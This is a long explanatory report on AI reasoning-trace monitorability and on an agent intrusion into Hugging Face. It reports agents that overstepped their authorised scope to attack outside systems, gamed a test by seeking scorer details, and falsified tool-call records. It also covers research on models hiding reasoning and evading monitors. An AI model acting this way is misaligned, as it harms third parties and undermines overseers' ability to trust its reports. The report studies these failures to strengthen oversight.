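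Guan and colleagues measured low monitorability when models reasoned only briefly. The web shop can partly control how long the model reasons by changing the reasoning-effort setting, or it could switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this switch can give similar performance and a more informative trace, but uses more computing power.

The researchers also found, in a preliminary result, that monitors often did substantially better when the model was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could read the reasoning behind its replies. This could help after an accident. The PocketOS "confession" was only a visible reply, but a provider could question the model again and read the reasoning behind its answers. An investigator would still have to treat that reasoning as an account given after the event.

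### Training against the trace

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating than monitors that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the incriminating thoughts during training, the model learned to omit them and went on cheating.

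Reinforcement learning can teach a model to leave cheating out of its trace even if the model never plans to deceive. Suppose a model attempts the same hard coding task many times. In some attempts it cheats and writes about it, in others it cheats without writing about it, and in a few it solves the task honestly. A penalty on incriminating thoughts lowers the reward only for the first group. Training then makes the other two kinds of attempt more likely, and if honest solutions are rare, the model mostly learns to cheat without writing about it.

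A trace without incriminating remarks may therefore come from a model that behaved well or from one whose training removed the remarks. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained some models with this kind of pressure, and their tests detected the damage. They describe these attempts as simple, so subtler damage might escape the tests.

OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models during training, but not GPT-5.5's. The company found no clear drop in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed in an outside review.

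About 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the grader, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind. Redwood Research concludes that the error significantly reduces confidence in the model's traces. The percentage alone doesn't show how much harm the error did, because that depends on what the grader scored. Penalizing suspicious remarks could have taught the model to leave them out of its reasoning, but there would have been little pressure on the reasoning if the grader scored only the finished work.

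Ordinary training can also shorten traces. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability on average in the models they followed. But on some tasks that the model could do with less reasoning, its traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell. The researchers list length penalties as another possible cause of decline, since rewarding a model for brevity also rewards it for leaving things out.

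### Following instructions about the trace

A model could also make its trace less informative during a run, if it can control what it writes in the trace. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of 14,076 tasks that measures this ability. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to think through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

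The 13 models tested in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* mostly failed to follow such instructions in their traces, with success rates from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then broke it again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its traces, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. The conference paper's abstract gives a success rate of 5% for instructions like the one about "chromosome".

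Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their success rate by at most four percentage points. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning, harder questions and more reinforcement learning. The success rate of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, dropped more than tenfold during training. Chen and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" but could not explain why control was so low.

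Avoiding a word is only a stand-in for what investigators worry about. One reader of Chen and colleagues' post was more concerned that a model might steer its reasoning towards a respectable excuse. Chen and colleagues expected this to be harder than avoiding a word, but had not tested it. They also noted that their tasks can't detect a calculation that a model does without writing anything.

A low control score does not guarantee an informative trace either. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models, using six of Guan and colleagues' tests. The relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test. A provider that offers only a control score has therefore not shown that someone reading the trace could catch its model misbehaving.

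### Tasks too hard to do silently

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down its steps on hard tasks, but may only tend to do so on easier ones. The need to write steps down is the stronger reason to expect evidence in the trace, because training can change a tendency fairly easily, but a model that stops writing down steps it needs will fail at the task. Korbak and colleagues think the behaviour that poses the most severe risks is likely to require extended reasoning.

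METR tested whether this held in early 2026 for the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to these models, including their raw traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. According to its *Progress Report March–June 2026*, METR combined information about how the companies had built the models with four benchmarks run without reasoning and experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

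METR concluded that the models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that none could carry out long chains of dependent steps without it. The models' design made such chains impossible without written reasoning, so the conclusion does not rest only on failed tests. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The grading errors show that such a statement can be honest and still miss accidental training.

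A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors. But the researcher had planned the attacks in notes, and METR judged that monitors reading those notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately. A model that has to plan an attack in its trace would expose itself in the same way.

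None of this helps much with a short command like the web shop's deletion. METR's findings also describe models from February and March 2026, and models can differ in how hard a task must be before they need to write things down.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body.

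| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from the trace, when OpenAI had told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, measured by how long a person takes (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

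CoT-Control reported a reassuring result, that models had little control over their reasoning traces, but half a year later this no longer held for OpenAI's newest model, Astra. GPT-5.5 had scored just 1.7% for control in the first test. Reinforcement learning had reduced OLMo's control over its trace, but Astra's control grew as that training went on.

Astra's traces became less useful without anyone telling it to hide anything. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, which did not try to influence what the model wrote, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when its traces were longer.

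The gap remained on two tests, one of which concerned destructive actions and is close to the web shop's case. In that test, a change to the input influenced what Astra did, but the trace gave a plausible reason unrelated to that change. In a coding test, Astra also tended to describe a workaround in milder terms, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but an investigator looking for evidence of a knowing violation would have less to quote from Astra's trace.

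The web shop's agent wrote only 412 tokens before the deletion. It ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model to which these results may not apply. If they do apply, the shop could infer even less from a trace that doesn't mention the planted line than the hint experiments suggest.

Astra's trace also became less informative when the model was told about monitoring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the instructions also mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed substantially more, though nobody had asked the model to evade it. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every attack. An investigator should therefore check whether the deployer's instructions told the agent that someone would read its reasoning.

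Other evidence suggests that the trace can remain informative. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while it wrote software. A monitor with access to both the trace and the actions looked for unrelated mathematics and detected it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which is what the argument from necessity predicts. The worst results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

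Astra's traces can still show that the model knew about a limit. UK AISI put Astra in simulated cyber exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. UK AISI examined a subset of the runs most likely to produce such attacks, and in every one Astra had reasoned in its trace about what was in scope. Sometimes Astra asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases, the raw trace showed that it had recognised the message as automated. An investigator with only the action log might have concluded that Astra mistook the message for approval.

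UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. Most of the text is still understandable, and some of the odd phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. Preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning may become harder to read later in a long run. Customers can see less of the reasoning, because up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on UK AISI's long cyber runs.

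OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its trace and is still investigating. It is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that changes to the model's design were not the cause. As Astra's control increased, so did its ability to act without written reasoning.

### Reasoning outside the text

All language models do some of their work without writing it down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this on 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

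UK AISI's result for Astra is about eight and a half times its result for Sol, an increase that would take about three years at one doubling a year. The two studies used different questions, and UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its score. If the figure is roughly right, a model can now do some work that takes a human half an hour without showing it in the trace, and that is enough for many small misdeeds.

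A change in model design could move even more of the reasoning out of the text. A looped Transformer sends the output of its last layer back to its first and runs the same layers again before it writes the next token. Ouro-2.6B, an open-weight looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token gets 192 layers of computation.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered reports that Astra is built this way. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A month later, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability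 of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) still described Astra's looped design as speculation.

Wang and colleagues tested how looping affects a trace. They gave two small Ouro models questions along with the right answer, presented as the user's guess, and told them not to reveal in their reasoning that they had used it. A monitor then checked the reasoning for an admission. They adjusted the monitor's score because a model might have answered correctly without the guess. If a model gets 80% of questions right with the guess and 60% without it, at least a quarter of its correct answers with the guess must depend on it, so a monitor that finds an admission in a quarter of those answers scores 100%.

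| Questions, smaller Ouro model | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

On the other five sets of tasks, extra loops made little difference to the trace. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. Looping can therefore make a trace less informative on some tasks when a model has a reason to hide something, at least in very small models. Nobody has shown that looping explains Astra's results, and OpenAI's account of the change in control suggests a cause other than the design.

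### What to ask the provider

An investigator who obtains a raw trace should also ask how the provider trained the model that produced it. In January, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that companies develop standards for measuring monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to deploy a model. Kokotajlo was still asking for a standard in September, so the investigator will probably have to ask for specific figures.

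| Question | How the answer affects the reading of the trace |
|---|---|
| Did any grader see the reasoning in training, in what share of episodes, and what did it reward? | If graders penalised suspicious remarks, a clean trace is weak evidence of innocence |
| Did training reward shorter reasoning? | The model may have learned to skip doubts and minor steps |
| How often do monitors catch this model from the trace alone, at the reasoning effort the agent used? | A good average may come from longer traces than the one in the case |
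| How well does the model follow instructions about its own reasoning? | If it does so easily, check whether anyone gave it such an instruction |
| How hard a task can it complete without writing? | If the harmful action was easier than that, silence about a cause proves little |
| Can it carry reasoning forward in any form other than text? | If so, even a hard task may leave less in the trace |

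The answers should cover the exact version of the model that ran the agent. Astra's control over its trace changed during training, and a grading error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. The investigator should also ask how and when the provider checked its answer to the first question. OpenAI had a policy against grading traces the whole time, but discovered the grading errors only after it built a system to look for them.

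## What did raw traces show in the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents, so it had their raw traces, and it later let outside investigators read them. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators each published an account. Hugging Face worked without the traces, so comparing the three accounts gives a fair idea of what the traces added.

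The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. An agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, the company ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

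OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet. On 8 July, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents also reached the internet through it. On 10 July they found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online. The next day they got into Hugging Face's production servers. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of these and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

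### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI had found stolen credentials during an internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies did not need raw traces to identify the attacker, because they could match records of what the agents did.

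Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face took them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and compared them with its own platform's logs.

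The agents had encrypted some of their material. With few other options, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to decipher most of it. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that leading closed models from Western companies refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

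Hugging Face could establish from these records which commands the agents ran, which credentials they touched and what data they reached. The records also gave a good picture of how the attackers worked. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* describes agents that tried another way in whenever one failed and kept exploring once inside.

The agents' goal was harder to establish. OpenAI had said early on that the models were trying to get ExploitGym's reference solutions, and what the agents took seemed to confirm this. According to Shivam, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. Help Net Security, drawing on a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, instead mentions three partial datasets of solutions to CyberGym, a similar test. The accounts disagree about which solutions the agents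 took, but in either case the agents were presumably looking for solutions.

The same post-mortem divides the intrusion into two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. Since the evening of 8 July, the agents had been exchanging thousands of messages inside OpenAI's systems about how to cheat the test. The attack grew out of these messages, but Hugging Face could see almost none of them.

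### What OpenAI gave the investigators

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They eventually worked with about 1,300 transcripts containing raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most entries were fragments of files, but they included about 63,000 separate messages.

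The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more, and handed over the full message board late on the last day. On a second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%.

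OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, the investigators could now trace 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

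The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. They also learned then that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that gave out hundreds of assignments. They had thought it was a stage of some project. They would have missed both facts if they had been given only two days and material selected by the provider.

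The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not test a stated reason by removing it and regenerating the rest of the trace.

Most actions also had no timestamps. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. This was a serious gap because hundreds of agents were learning from each other, and the investigators needed the order of events to tell who had copied whom. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. When they tested this method on times they already knew, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours.

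OpenAI provided credits for its models, of which the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth, and made nine researchers available for conversations.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions online so they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but conclude that most of the agents had a different main purpose. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any of their tasks, including the impossible ones.

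They did not think this would be enough. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. So they hoped to learn how the scorer worked by finding records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face, or even the scorer's source code.

The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment and note every motive that appeared in the agents' reasoning.

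| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records for either purpose. The disagreement with OpenAI is therefore mostly about emphasis.

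The agents' behaviour fits the motives they wrote down, which matters because stated motives alone are weak evidence, as the blackmail experiments showed. The agents kept working after they had the flags. Some near the end of their runs also left small programs to report on the scorer after they had stopped. One of these programs sent back the beginning of the command that started it, which would have been no use to an agent seeking only an answer.

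The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no check of this kind, and the agents would have got full marks by submitting the flags they had generated. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have come largely from a mistake about how OpenAI would mark a test. The traces can still accurately reflect the agents' reasoning, even though the agents were mistaken about the scorer.

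As with the web shop's deleted table, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the agents had wanted only the answers, keeping the answers off Hugging Face might have removed the reason for the attack. But agents that hope for any clue about their grading have a reason to search every system they can get into. Many of the agents in this attack had no clear idea what they would find. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and later coordinated much of the attack, reasoned that records of other agents' failed attempts "could have novel exploration" in them.

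### What the agents knew

The web shop's agent may have deleted the real orders by mistake, but the traces largely rule out a mistake in the Hugging Face case. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for such remarks and often found them. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of its task. The sample is small for 700 attackers, although the quoted remarks are hard to interpret any other way.

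Instructions from other agents probably also played some part. Agents on the message board received requests and assignments from each other, and a quarter of the 100 agents in the table mentioned one when they joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that agents may have taken these messages as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it now believes that this training carried over to improvised channels. An agent could therefore know that the attack was out of bounds and still believe it was following a legitimate request from another agent.

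A few agents held back. One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and took no part in the attack. Another had a stolen credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using other stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). Across the roughly 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

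Much of this story would have come out even without access to the agents' reasoning. The agents posted their messages through tool calls, so an ordinary action log would also contain those messages.

| Question | Actions and messages alone | What the raw traces added |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Matching credentials and a server name led to OpenAI | Nothing that the companies needed |
| How did the agents cooperate? | Requests, assignments and vetoes on the board | Why an agent took on work that could not help its own score |
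| What did they want? | They took test solutions, and many messages concerned the scorer | The motives of individual agents when they joined |
| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Some gave malicious changes harmless-looking labels | Plain statements that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Did any hold back? | The veto on the board | The agent that declined, and its reason |
| Did any think of telling a human? | None told anyone | A few considered it, and one decided it was not its task |

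The traces made the largest difference on the fourth question. An agent that used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code described the change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". A prosecutor would cite that label as evidence, but the agent might have chosen it for many reasons. A statement in the trace that the user had authorised only the target server is much better evidence of a knowing violation.

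This case is also unusually easy to investigate from actions alone, because hundreds of agents had to explain their goals and reasons to each other on the message board. The web shop's agent worked alone, so its action log would contain no comparable explanations.

### The falsified action records

In this case, agents tampered with the action log and left their reasoning alone. Investigators usually trust the log, because ordinary software writes it, and worry instead that the reasoning is unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that agents had falsified records of tool calls, so the transcript showed a false command or result. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" was recorded as returning "SPOOFTEST".

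Every case of transcript tampering that the investigators found was a small and obvious trial, but the agents' interest in tampering went further. At least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their transcripts, and about half did under looser criteria. They wanted to show the automated scorer a legitimate-looking route to the flag. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about altering transcripts only to fool this scorer, never to fool people.

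The same agents wrote about these plans openly in their reasoning, where a scorer with the full transcript would have read them. The investigators searched all transcripts for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents were so unconcerned about the scorer reading their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, so the models may have learned that graders ignore it, or the agents may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

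If OpenAI had handed over only the action logs, the investigators would have had a partly false record and fewer signs that it was false, though they could still have seen the agents' preparations for the falsification among the logged actions. Hugging Face's platform logs are a useful check on that record because OpenAI's tool system did not produce them.

These agents did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. If they had, they would have had the same motive to falsify it, so reasoning is not necessarily safer from tampering in general. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, wrote much less in its trace when OpenAI's instructions mentioned a monitor.

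The 7% is also probably too low. The investigators' search missed some falsified records they knew about from other sources, and a good enough falsification might leave nothing to find. They think large-scale undetected tampering is unlikely, because they would then expect to have seen some mediocre attempts. They also found no agent that had succeeded in changing its transcript after the fact, though many had that goal. They could not rule this out, partly because agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period the investigation covered.

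OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues say the falsified results appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report says so. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

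### AI analysts

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then read selected passages themselves. They therefore relied partly on summaries, as customers do, but could open the original text whenever they doubted the agents' account.

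There was good reason to doubt the analysis agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worrying for an investigation of motives, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it wrote up the malicious change labelled as network diagnostics, it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to re-examine the case, suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

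GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They could not rule out that reading the transcripts made the model more inclined to side with the attackers.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A quotation in which an agent admits to breaking the rules is fairly reliable, because a person can look it up. But a finding that something rarely happened, such as the conclusion that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans, depends on the analysis agents having noticed every instance. The investigators say that their searches may have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that such thoughts were rare, and their own monitoring, which was not yet complete, had found nothing notable when the investigators spoke to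 them.

OpenAI's cyber filters initially interfered with the investigators' analysis, a problem Hugging Face had also met. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version of the model without the filters, whereas Hugging Face had to find another model while trying to contain a live attack.

### Publication terms and independence

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, read the raw traces in full, as far as they could tell, but the public cannot. OpenAI agreed at the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the published version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and marked the parts whose meaning they were unsure of.

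Readers of the public report therefore depend on summaries again for much of the evidence. These paraphrases come from people who could read the original and had no product to protect, so they are better than a provider's automatic summaries. But readers still can't use them to settle disputes about wording, such as whether an agent wrote that an action was forbidden or only that it might be.

OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained the main model and how large the agents' budgets were. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement is sensible because it lets a company keep its secrets without letting it quietly remove a finding, though it works only if the investigators are willing to complain.

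There are fair grounds to question the investigation's independence. OpenAI decided whom to invite, defined the period, supplied the transcripts, provided the model that analysed them, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge being aware of this during the work. They did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and they write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction.

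The investigators say they still stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they describe OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming. The record gives them considerable support. OpenAI filled many of the gaps they pointed out in the data, and they published a finding about falsified transcripts that fits poorly with OpenAI's own report. They discovered it only in their last two days on site, which would have given them an easy excuse to leave it out if they had been anxious to please OpenAI.

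The agreed scope is a bigger problem than any sign of bias. OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether it responded well, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents. The investigators could answer all seven questions honestly without addressing the ones most uncomfortable for OpenAI. Whether outsiders should have a right to such access without an invitation is a separate question.

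Training was out of scope too, so the only account of how the agents came to behave this way is OpenAI's. The company reviewed raw traces from its training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the website it was using did not allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI says such rewards can reinforce the habit of breaking out of a task's limits. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing something so unflattering, but Wijk and colleagues had no opportunity to test it.

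### The traces that nobody was watching

OpenAI had access to the reasoning throughout the attack but was not monitoring it. The company had focused its monitoring of reasoning on staff using its models for coding, and less on research runs such as this one. It claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

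The timing is credible because, in OpenAI's chronology, an agent posted on the new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 60 hours before a Hugging Face server first leaked internal information at 04:38 on 11 July. The agents also reasoned very explicitly, so a monitor would have had plenty to find. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it does not report how many false alarms the same system would have raised among tens of thousands of other runs.

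On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have made the danger clearer by quoting agents discussing what they were about to do, but its alerts would still have helped only if someone acted on them. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

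Reading the reasoning may not have been necessary to stop the attack. OpenAI's coding product has a safeguard that reviews risky tool calls before they run, but OpenAI had not applied it to the tests involved in the incident. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on some transcripts from the incident, the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

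## Who can obtain raw traces after an incident, and on what terms?

Wijk and colleagues read the traces behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them. They could not have forced it to hand over anything. Outside readers have mostly depended on a provider's consent, and the terms differ even between projects at the same company. Regulators and courts can compel more, but laws on AI incidents mostly require an account of what happened and don't mention the model's reasoning.

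### The deployer

The web shop can ask its provider to decrypt the reasoning blocks it saved, but it can require this only if its contract gives it that right. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the shop noticed the missing orders after six weeks, the provider might already have deleted its copy of the run. The shop should therefore immediately ask the provider to preserve the run, and can negotiate later over who may read it. The request should specifically mention the raw trace, because "inputs and outputs" may not include it.

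Ezell and colleagues want providers to store complete logs for a default period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. Providers could keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making financial decisions or using people's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention, and suggest that providers be strict about who qualifies. Strict rules would be a real problem for a hospital or a law firm, which may be willing to use an agent only if the provider keeps nothing. Such a customer could instead rely on encrypted blocks it has saved itself.

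### The people harmed

A victim usually has no contract with the provider, and may not even know that an agent caused the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had meant to run the tests offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the activity, so they had no reason to ask for a trace until Anthropic contacted them.

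Hugging Face did notice, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose public pressure over a lawsuit. TechSpot reported that he asked OpenAI to release complete traces of its models' actions so that researchers would not have to rely on the company's summary. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* says he also wanted $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a technical report after finishing its review. The public eventually got that report and the outside investigation, but not the full traces.

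The action log gives a victim most of what it needs to clean up, such as which passwords the agent used and which files it copied. But the trace may reveal a weakness that the agent noticed but never exploited, which the victim would want to fix before someone else finds it. The victim may therefore want to read the trace privately before anyone publishes it.

### Independent evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR raw traces for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies could not block the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information, and they could redact or anonymise that information. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly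 defensible nor particularly relevant.

Letting providers leave silently may have been a reasonable concession to persuade four rivals to join a pilot, but it would be a serious weakness in an incident investigation. A provider could withdraw after investigators found something damaging in the traces, and the public might never learn that the investigation had happened.

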